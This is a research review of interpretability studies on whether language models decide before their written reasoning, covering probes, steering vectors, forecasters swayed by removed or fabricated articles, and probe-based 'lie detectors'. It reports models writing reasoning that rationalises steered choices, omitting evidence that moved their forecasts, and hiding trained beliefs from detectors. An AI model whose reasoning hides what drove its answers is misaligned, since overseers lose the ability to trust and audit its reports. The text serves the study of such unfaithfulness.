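Many language models can call tools, which are outside programs such as a calculator or a weather service. The prompt describes the available tools, and the model uses one by writing a structured request instead of an ordinary reply. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call a tool.

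The requests came from two datasets. In When2Call, about 57% of requests need a tool. For the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing details or explain that no tool fits. The second dataset, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple tool requests with requests that match none of the available tools.

A linear probe at the last token before the reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The probe did much worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning but was almost perfect by the end. Its predictions before and after the reasoning agreed on more than 80% of requests and changed on the rest.

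These scores don't establish that the model had already made a choice. The tool descriptions are part of the prompt, and in When2Call the list of tools is sometimes empty, so a probe could score well by detecting an empty list or an obvious match between a tool and the request. A classifier given only the words of the prompt, like the one Mendi and Bent used, would show how much of the score such cues explain, but Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report one.

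The probe could also be detecting whether the model needs a tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, labelled a tool as necessary when the model failed a task without it. Probes predicted this label before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found that four models called tools they didn't need, or failed to call tools they needed, on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems. A probe that predicts tool calls on such problems must therefore detect more than whether the model needs a tool. On When2Call, the right choice is often clear from the prompt, so it is harder to separate the need for a tool from the decision to call one.

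### Steering the choice

Esakkiraja and colleagues built their steering vector from average activations just before the reasoning, on requests with and without a tool call:

h′ = h + α(μ_tool − μ_no tool)

When α is 1, this moves the average "no tool" activation to the average "tool" activation. The researchers used values of 4, 8 and 12, or 10, 20 and 30 for GLM on BFCL, where the activations were much larger. They added the vector on 100 requests for which the model normally made no call, and subtracted it on 100 for which it normally made one. These are the results at the strongest setting:

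| Model and benchmark | α | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 12 | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 12 | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 12 | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 30 | 58% | 79% |

(The abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. Weaker steering changed as few as 3% of decisions in reasoning mode.)

The wide range matters because the probe did well in all four cases. If the direction it found largely determined the decision, a strong push along it should change most decisions in every case. But on When2Call, GLM still made 89 of 100 tool calls. The push may have been too weak, since GLM received much larger multiples on BFCL, but tripling α from 4 to 12 only raised the share of changed decisions from 10% to 11%.

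The vector may also have been poor. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the activation differences used to compute a vector point in similar directions and the two groups of activations are clearly separated along it. Measuring both would help show whether steering failed because of the vector or because the decision depends on something else.

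On average, the model's unsteered reasoning was longer for decisions that steering flipped than for those it didn't. This held in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, though in one the difference was tiny. For steering that suppressed Qwen's tool calls on When2Call, the averages were 537 tokens for decisions that flipped and 208 for those that didn't. If models reason longer when a choice is difficult, steering mostly changed close decisions. A flip rate would then depend partly on how many close decisions a benchmark contains.

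Steering was also less effective when Qwen answered without reasoning. On When2Call, the strongest setting induced tool calls on 29% of requests, compared with 62% with reasoning, and suppressed 18%, compared with 49%. If the vector worked only by changing a decision made before the reasoning, turning the reasoning off should have made little difference.

A likely explanation is that the researchers added the vector throughout the prompt and at every token the model wrote, so reasoning gave the vector hundreds of extra tokens to act on. Although the vector was found before the reasoning, the experiment therefore doesn't test the effect of adding it only before the reasoning.

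### What happens to the reasoning after a flip

In one example, a user asks Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen normally explains that it can't play music. With steering, it reasons that the correct action is to set the volume to 100, and does so.

In another example, the user wants a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Qwen normally searches for one. When the researchers steered it away from calling tools, it wrote almost three times as much reasoning, including about whether the city's name needed a state, and then asked the user for more details.

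When the decision flipped, the average length of the reasoning increased in all eight combinations, by 5% to 102%. But it also more than doubled in some cases where the decision stayed the same, so longer reasoning is a sign that steering disturbed the model but doesn't show that the decision changed.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the steered and unsteered responses, and kept the comparisons on which both judges agreed. These included 161 induced tool calls across both models and benchmarks. In 108, the steered response invented facts, settings or user wishes. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle, such as a missing detail, but dismissed it on weak grounds.

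Of the 88 flips that suppressed a tool call, 32 involved visible wavering between the two actions, 29 involved extra hedging, and 23 were fluent arguments for not calling a tool. The researchers describe the reasoning as rationalising the flip, but that description fits the induced calls better than the suppressed ones.

Even for induced calls, the task explains some of the invented details. If a request lacks a detail that a tool requires, the model has to make it up to complete the call. Invented details would therefore appear whether the decision came before the reasoning or resulted from it. Steering might have first distorted the reasoning, and that might have led to the call.

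### Answers available before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, addresses this possibility more directly. They tested five instruction-trained models, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5, ranging from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism or whether a statement about sport is plausible.

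The study starts from the premise that models can often answer these questions without their written reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They then tested three hypotheses:

1. A probe can read the final answer from activations before the reasoning.
2. Steering along the probe's direction changes the answer more than equally large changes in other directions.
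3. When steering leads to a wrong answer, the reasoning will contain false premises or a conclusion that doesn't follow from true ones.

They built the probe by subtracting the average activation for "no" answers from the average for "yes" answers, measured at the colon after "Let's think step by step". They scored each new question by how closely its activation pointed in the direction of this difference. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 1.00 on three of the tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction.

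Logical deduction was also the task where written reasoning helped most, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, for example, from 65.4% to 89.6%. The probe's lower scores on this task fit the idea that models work out those answers while writing. The researchers also randomised which answer was option A, so the probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for a letter.

The steering experiments added the vector, multiplied by up to 20, at every token after the prompt. The control experiments added random vectors of the same size, perpendicular to the probe's direction. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random ones in every model and task. Flip rates for random directions levelled off near 50%, which is what a damaged model would produce by guessing. The difference was clearest in the 7-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, where random directions had less effect.

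This comparison rules out random damage as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out a general bias toward one answer. A vector that made the model answer "no" to everything would flip every "yes" without changing how the model assessed any particular question.

### Three kinds of faulty reasoning

Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify the reasoning behind the wrong answers that steering produced:

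- **Confabulation** uses a false premise to support the answer. One model stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible.
- **Non-entailment** states true premises but draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. One model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement that limes were the cheapest to be implausible.
- **Hallucination**, as the study uses the term, combines a false premise with a conclusion that doesn't follow.

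In a random sample of 200 classified responses, the judge labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, 108 as hallucination and five as sound. When it classified them again, it gave 81.5% the same label. Hallucination made up more than half of the sample and became more common as steering got stronger, although the abstract emphasises confabulation and non-entailment.

The researchers argue that confabulation is evidence against a general collapse of reasoning, because a model must choose a false premise that supports the answer. This is reasonable for cases of confabulation, but the many hallucinations suggest that collapse still accounts for some of the flips.

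Cox and colleagues also use non-entailment to argue that steering doesn't work only by changing the written reasoning. If the reasoning still supports the original answer, something else must have changed the conclusion. But the steering vector was still active when the model wrote its final answer, so it could have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering just before the final answer.

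So confabulation could occur because steering changed the reasoning, and non-entailment because it changed the final word. Neither requires a decision made in advance.

### A decision or a concept?

The most important alternative explanation is that the direction represents a general concept, such as plausibility, rather than a dedicated signal for "my answer is yes". Cox and colleagues conclude that this is probably what the probes found. When they applied the logit lens to the direction, they found words such as "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for social behaviour, though many of the other top words made no sense. They still call such a concept a "pre-committed answer" when it is enough to determine the answer.

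That name blurs the distinction between representing a concept and deciding on an answer. Suppose a model reads that a soldier at Iwo Jima spoke into his iPhone. It may represent the scene as impossible before it decides how to answer. Within each task, the concept and the answer always go together, so these experiments can't separate them. Researchers could help separate them by reversing the question and asking whether the sentence is free of anachronisms. A signal for "impossible" would then stay the same, while a signal for "yes" would reverse.

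Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) later found something similar for tool calls in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* They compared coding prompts that differed by one verb. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B called a tool when the prompt said "write" but replied in text when it said "discuss". They averaged the resulting activation differences at layer 24 to get a vector.

They traced much of this vector to features that are active when the request makes a tool unnecessary. The format instructions in the prompt make calling a tool the default, and these features suppress that default, much as features for known names suppress the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers switched off the five most influential features, the model called a tool on 25.5% of the "discuss"-type prompts, even though the wording of the prompts hadn't changed. The vector therefore seems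 to encode the model's assessment of the request, which then affects the decision.

### How well the controls work

The three studies differ in how strongly they steered and what they used for comparison:

| Study | Multiple of the average difference | Where the researchers added it | Result with a comparison vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | 4 to 12, or 10 to 30 for GLM on BFCL | The prompt and every token written | 0% flips with an unrelated true-or-false direction of similar size |
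| Cox and colleagues | 2 to 20 | Every token after the prompt | Up to about 50% flips with random directions of the same size |
| Gong and colleagues | 1 | The last token of the prompt | 1.5% and 0% flips with a random vector of the same size |

Gong and colleagues tested their vector on long telecom conversations that they had not used to build it. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it induced calls on 70.0% of turns that normally had none. This is the strongest causal evidence of the three because the change was small, brief and close to a difference that occurs naturally. But the model made its decision in the next token, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would persist through a long chain of thought.

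Matching the size of a vector is only one possible control. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also tested vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupted unrelated prompts as much as the real ones did. The real vectors had an average effect of 0.124 on the intended behaviour, while the effects of all the controls were near zero. The paper warns that such a specific effect does not show that a direction is the only mechanism behind a behaviour.

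Large multiples can also push activations outside their normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions, including ones based on average differences, often do this. This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but misleading if that part activates a normally unused route, as in the example from Makelov and colleagues.

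In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested for such routes by planting artificial ones in four models. The distance between a changed activation and the nearest natural one poorly predicted which interventions used them (AUROC 0.21 to 0.62), so checking that steered activations look normal is not enough to rule these routes out. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual neurons outside their normal range, though one method reached about 30% on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen multiplied average differences by at most 5, so the low rates may not hold at multiples of 12, 20 or 30.

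Even a perfectly natural change to a state would show only that the state can influence a decision, not that it normally does. This concern is greater for reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, the probe still scored above 0.9 on anachronisms, but steering changed barely more answers than random directions did. Esakkiraja and colleagues left that model out of their steering experiments because they thought its architecture required a different technique, so the failure may be partly due to the steering method.

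Researchers can also look for early decisions without steering. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied whether four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B, refuse or comply with requests. A probe at the first reasoning token predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The researchers also sampled 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, and the majority outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. For most of these prompts, the models didn't need reasoning to reach their usual decision. But when they did reason, they could have reached the same decision through the reasoning instead of keeping an earlier one.

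## Finding which evidence moved a forecast

Researchers can also test what a decision depends on by changing a model's input text rather than its activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026) does this for predictions of real events. The researchers removed news articles from the prompts or added false ones to find out which articles moved the forecast. They then compared the model's written reasoning with a probe of its activations as possible records of that influence.

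### The forecasters and their questions

The main model is Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis trained to make forecasts. Some experiments use a larger version, EF-32B, or two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

The questions come from OpenForesight, a dataset described in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025). Language models turned news stories into questions that someone could have asked before the event, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Most prompts include five passages from articles published at least a month before the outcome. The model reasons in writing, then gives a short answer and the probability that the answer is right.

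Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right about 37% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 50%. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, the share of responses that agreed with the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but average confidence stayed near 50%. Accuracy was 86% to 94% when the articles mentioned the correct answer and 26% to 33% when they did not, although events that the news has already anticipated may also be easier to predict.

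The study's researchers work for Eternis and for Goodfire, which makes Silico, the platform that ran the experiments. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes Silico as having an agent that plans and runs experiments. In this study, Silico worked autonomously with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed and edited the designs and findings. Both companies benefit if probes look useful, so it matters whether the study compares probes fairly with the alternatives.

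### How well the probes were calibrated

The researchers trained probes to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The probes combine activations across many tokens before classifying them. One type averages the activations, and another is the attention probe used in *Reasoning Theater*. A third, the covariance probe, records which activations tend to rise and fall together over the text.

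| Model | Probe ECE | Stated confidence ECE | Probe AUROC | Stated confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

In Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The stated confidence was too high mainly in the upper range. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 were right 44% of the time. Replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 would remove much of that error without reading any activations.

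The paper concludes that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The calibration result is weak support for this, because the probe was trained on thousands of forecasts labelled right or wrong, and its calibration could come from those labels instead of from any information the model has about its own accuracy. A separate experiment on mathematics problems shows how much such labels can help. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state its confidence, recalibrated statements had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), though the probe was better at ranking.

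The researchers also chose the 8B model's probe after comparing types, layers and positions on the same test questions they used to report its performance, which tends to make the chosen probe look better than it is. The probe was still better calibrated on two other question sets, with an ECE of 0.064 against 0.089 on sports news and 0.140 against 0.178 on Al Jazeera stories.

The GLM results are better evidence that activations contain information missing from the stated confidence, because the probes also ranked answers better than the stated confidence did. For GLM-4.5-Air, this advantage held after excluding responses that had already stated a probability during the reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, excluding responses that had already drafted an answer left an advantage of 0.055, too small to distinguish from zero.

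### Removing an article

For the removal test, the researchers took 354 questions with at least one article and deleted the articles one at a time. They sampled three responses to each version of the prompt and measured an article's impact as the change in average stated probability:

impact = |average probability with the article − average probability without it|

They measured the change in the reasoning by comparing wording:

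text change = similarity among the original responses − similarity between the original and new responses

This subtraction accounts for the model wording its reasoning differently each time. Suppose the original responses have a similarity of 0.40 to one another. If their similarity to the responses generated without the article is 0.30, the text change is 0.10. If it is also 0.40, the text change is zero, and removing the article has changed the wording no more than chance would.

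Across 1,303 removals, impact and text change had a rank correlation of only 0.22. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than expected by chance. The paper's term for this is "stealth influence".

Chance could account for some of these cases, because three responses are too few to average out random variation in the stated probability. If the probabilities followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of just 0.066 between responses to the same prompt, about 35% of removals, the share the researchers observed, would pass the 0.05 threshold even if no article had any effect. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), Lu and Zhang ran a similar forecaster, built on Qwen 2.5 7B, twice on the same questions. Its probabilities differed by 0.06 on average between the two runs, even though each was the median of five samples.

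Chandak and colleagues found that supplying articles raised accuracy by 9 to 18% across models, so articles matter in general. But the removed article probably had no effect in some of the 460 cases. Faithful reasoning would not change in those cases, so counting them as hidden influence inflates the 23%.

The test could also miss real influence in other ways. The impact measure uses the stated probability but not the answer attached to it. If removing an article made the model switch from one candidate at 0.6 to another at 0.6, the measured impact would be zero. Removing one of two articles that report the same fact may also leave the forecast unchanged, even if the model relied on that fact.

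Comparing wording is also a crude way to compare reasoning, because changing "likely" to "unlikely" reverses an argument but leaves almost every word in place. The 23% is therefore best read as a sign that reasoning text can fail to show an article's influence, not as an estimate of how often that happens.

### Adding a false article

The insertion test gave very different results. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions, and a Claude Sonnet model judged whether the forecaster's reasoning mentioned the article and whether it accepted it. The forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it on 14.7%. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 12 questions, which is 2.5% of the total and 2.9% of those where the article influenced it.

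The 2.9% is a lenient count because the researchers treated a question as open if any one of its three responses cited the article. Counting responses separately raises the figure to 3.8%, which is still low.

This is consistent with the 23% from the removal test, because the researchers looked for a change in wording there, while a judge looked for a mention of the article here. An invented article written to push a forecast one way is also likely to stand out more than an ordinary news passage. A closer comparison would measure how often the original reasoning cited the genuine articles whose removal moved the forecast.

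Larger models follow false evidence too. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. One fabricated article reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had opposed it. A genuine article in the same position changed forecasts about a third as often, so most of the effect came from the false claim rather than from adding a document.

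The forecasting study has no comparison of this kind, and Lu and Zhang's results suggest it needs one. In their three forecasters, adding five balanced articles moved 17% to 32% of eligible forecasts across the 50% line, while adding five fabricated ones moved 62% to 77%.

A model can also cite a source openly without weighing it properly, so its reasoning can mention a piece of evidence without showing how much it contributed to the forecast. In Lu and Zhang's examples, the model's reasoning cited fabricated articles as "recent confirmed developments". The fabricated articles had almost the same effect whether they were attributed to a major news agency or an obscure website. When Zhang and Stadie supplied two fabricated articles that supported opposite outcomes, the model noted the conflict in its written rationale but still gave a confident forecast.

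### Comparing the probe with the reasoning

The researchers next checked whether a probe captured the changes that were missing from the reasoning. They used an attention probe at layer 20 of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, trained like the others to predict correctness. For each pair of prompts, they compared the change in the probe's output with the change in the stated probability.

Across all 1,792 removals and insertions, the sizes of the changes in the probe and in the stated probability had a rank correlation of 0.57. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of all cases and in 78.5% of the 107 cases of apparent stealth influence.

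The paper compares the probe's correlation of 0.57 with the text's 0.22, but the two figures cover different cases. The text figure comes only from removals, while the probe figure also includes 489 insertions, many of which moved the forecast. Mixing strong and weak interventions can raise a correlation even if the probe is no better at ranking the weak ones. Another difference is that the probe outputs a probability, while the text measure counts shared words. A fairer test would compare the probe on removals alone with a language model that reads both pieces of reasoning and estimates how far the forecast moved.

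The 84% is harder to dismiss, and it is good evidence that the probe tracks something closely related to the model's stated confidence. The right baseline may be above 50%, however, if most of the changes were in the same direction. Both signals track correctness about equally well, which makes a close relationship less surprising. If the probe reads activations late in the reasoning, it may also detect the probability that the model is about to write.

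### Why "lie detector" is the wrong name

The study describes its probes as able to "function as lie detectors". In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use a common definition of lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. Reasoning that leaves out an influential article does not meet this definition, because the omission need not make any sentence false and the model may have no internal record that the article changed its forecast. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) points out that lie detectors are often probes for false statements, and finds that some models can mislead without making any. The forecasting probe was not trained to detect even false statements, because its training labels record only whether forecasts came true.

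The probe also doesn't identify the cause of a change. If a researcher runs the same prompt twice and the model happens to state 0.5 and then 0.7, the reading of a probe that tracks confidence should also rise, even though the evidence is identical. The same rise after an article is removed shows only that the model's state has changed. The researcher can attribute the change to the article because they removed it, but only if the change is larger than the usual variation between runs.

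The probe also needs both versions of the prompt. Once the model has answered both, its stated probabilities already show how far the forecast moved, so the probe adds little to the audit. It would be more useful if it could detect hidden influence from a single response.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes for that purpose. They asked Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's suggestion that the answer was A. They labelled a response as influenced if the model switched to the hinted option. They always took the model's most probable token, so random sampling could not cause the switch.

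The probes then had to distinguish responses influenced by the hint from those in which the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway, using only responses whose reasoning did not mention the hint. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, which read the text, and probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as it did. The training labels came from a change in the prompt, so these probes learned to predict whether the hint influenced the response. Other probes could often recover the hinted option even when the model had ignored it, so a decodable hint was not always influential.

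*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes its own probes more carefully, calling unfaithfulness "linearly decodable" and treating steering as separate evidence about causes. Actual lie detection is also less reliable than the label implies. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide particular beliefs and tested three detectors that use activations or token probabilities. The detectors' median balanced accuracy was 0.50 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. When the original models were prompted to lie, it was 0.81 to 0.85. A language model that read the trained models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their reasoning.

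### Forecasts available before the reasoning

The forecasting study also tested how much reasoning contributed to the forecast by forcing EF-32B to answer immediately and comparing the results with its usual forecasts. On the main test set, the model's average stated confidence on each question with reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its average without reasoning. Forced and usual answers matched 67% of the time on that set, and 64% and 56% of the time on two sets of later questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set.

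The paper concludes that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. The confidence scores support this better than the answers do, since about a third of the answers changed on the main set. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and kept the same wrong answer in 72%. In the remaining cases, roughly 24%, the model apparently moved to a different wrong answer. Reasoning can therefore change a forecast without making it more accurate. Some of these changes may be random, since the smaller forecaster often gave different answers to the same question even when it reasoned every time.

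The task may explain why reasoning helped so little. The model can often find the answer at once if the articles contain it, and longer reasoning cannot supply missing news. The researchers found a similar pattern when they divided the questions into thirds by the entropy of the forced answers. Accuracy with reasoning was 56% in the third where the model concentrated its probability on one answer, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the third where it spread its probability most widely. Reasoning added about two percentage points in the first third and four in each of the others.

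The researchers used this spread to decide when the model could skip its reasoning. A simple classifier took the forced-answer probabilities as input and determined whether the model answered at once or reasoned as usual. This cut generated tokens by 30% to 47% across the test sets and kept accuracy within about one percentage point of full reasoning. A similar rule based on stated confidence did worse, because stated confidence reflected how hard a question was more than whether reasoning would change the answer.

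Forced answering could also improve the search for influential evidence. A single pass through the model gives probabilities for the candidate answers, so comparing results with and without an article would not depend on three random samples. The comparison would show whether the model switched answers as well as whether its confidence changed. If removing an article changed these probabilities, the article's influence would have begun before the model wrote any reasoning, which could explain why that influence is sometimes missing from the written reasoning. The study tested article removal on the 8B model and forced answering on EF-32B, so it cannot show whether the two findings are connected.

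## Whether a model uses the features that a probe reads

The forecasting study changed the model's input but did not directly change the activations that its probes read, so it could not show whether the model relies on the features the probes found. Any result that rests on a probe alone has the same limitation, because the model's later layers have their own weights and may use different features.

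### Control tasks and amnesic probing

The usual tests for this problem come from research on how earlier language models represent grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked a more basic question, whether a probe finds information in the activations or learns the task on its own. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them.

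They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This control is stricter than the random labels in *Reasoning Theater*, because the same words recur in new sentences, where a probe that has memorised them can succeed.

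In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes' AUROC was on average 0.284 higher than the control probes'.

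Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model needs the information by removing it. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then ran the rest of the model on the altered activations. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

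These are some of their results for the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

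A probe could easily find where phrases start, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is a small sample. The result for phrases also depended on whether BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as BERT's developers had done in training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point.

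### What a truth probe weights and what changes the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to the individual features that make up a probe's direction. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". A probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

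They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, as Ferrando and colleagues did for known and unknown names. Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ and an activity fᵢ, which is zero for most features on any one prompt. A probe with weights w then gives an activation h approximately this score:

w · h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

The researchers ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features in two ways. The probe ranking used the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction dᵢ lines up with the probe w. The output ranking used the average size of ∂M/∂fᵢ, which measures how much the answer margin M between "True" and "False" would change if the feature's activity fᵢ changed slightly.

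The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features and 22 of their top 200, far more than the roughly 0.6 and 2.4 expected by chance. Still, most of the features that line up with the probe are not the ones the output is most sensitive to.

The researchers then subtracted groups of features from the activations. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Gemma still answered "True" or "False" every time. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

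The contrast was smaller in the robustness checks. Over five repetitions, removing shared features flipped 10.5% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 5.9%. When the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. The random group is also a weak control, because removing inactive features changes nothing. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports the same problem in its own random-feature test. Removing the 16 shared features flipped more answers than removing the 16 most aligned with the probe, even though the shared ones made up only 5.7% of the activation's size and the others 13.9%, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the result.

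The paper's title goes further than its evidence, because the probe's direction as a whole did affect the answers:

| Removed from the activations | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features to which the output is most sensitive | 5.4% |
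| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Choosing features by alignment alone failed. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 adds nothing to the probe's score if its activity is zero, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activity of 10 adds 2. Once the researchers took activity into account, they could use the probe to find features with almost the full effect of the direction, without any information about the model's output. Output sensitivity alone was no better a guide than alignment alone, so the output ranking isn't a list of the features Gemma uses either.

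Removing the shared features changed 86 of Gemma's 800 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". This is partly because Gemma had answered "True" 710 times, but 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features may therefore make Gemma more likely to answer "True" in general, instead of carrying information about which statements are true. Subtracting a feature removes both its average activity and its variation between statements. Mean ablation would keep the average and show how much of the effect depends on the statement.

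### Readable early in training

A direction that has no effect on a model's output early in training might gain one later. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for this in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved during training. The study covers six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four kinds of simple task. In each case, Xun trained a probe, added a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction, and compared the resulting change in the answer margin with the changes caused by random vectors of the same length.

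The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from step 1,000 onward at every model size. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the answer margin was 0.52 at step 1,000 and passed 0.9 only at step 143,000. Steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step, and chance alone would produce about two exceptions. In four of the five exceptions, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering pushed answers the wrong way. In the fifth, the largest model at step 8,000, it helped, but the effect had disappeared by step 16,000.

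According to the paper's subtitle, representations "Become Readable Before They Become Causal", but steering never became reliable, so Xun could not measure how long this lag lasts. Xun did measure how long the model's answers lagged behind the probe, and in the largest model that lag lasted for nearly all of training. The probes were also nearly perfect at step 1,000, when the models could barely do the tasks, so the label may be easy to recover from the words of the prompt. Probing an untrained copy of each model would show how much of the signal comes from training.

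Xun argues that later layers increasingly ignore the direction. Activity along it grew by up to 57 times during training, while the effect of a fixed steering push, divided by that activity, stayed below 0.11%. But this ratio falls whenever activity grows, even if the effect of the push stays the same. Multiplying the effect by the activity better estimates what the direction normally contributes. For the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model, the product is about 0.005 logits, which is tiny, although effects smaller than about 0.03 logits could not be distinguished from noise.

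Steering was ineffective at every strength Xun tried, so it is unlikely that the steering was just slightly too weak. The models could still use the same information in a form that the probe's direction doesn't capture. Repeating the experiment on two sizes of OLMo 2, another model family, gave similar results, but Xun considers them weak confirmation. The finding doesn't hold for every direction related to a model's answers, since steering confidence changed how often Gemma 3 27B abstained.

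### Detecting an error without repairing it

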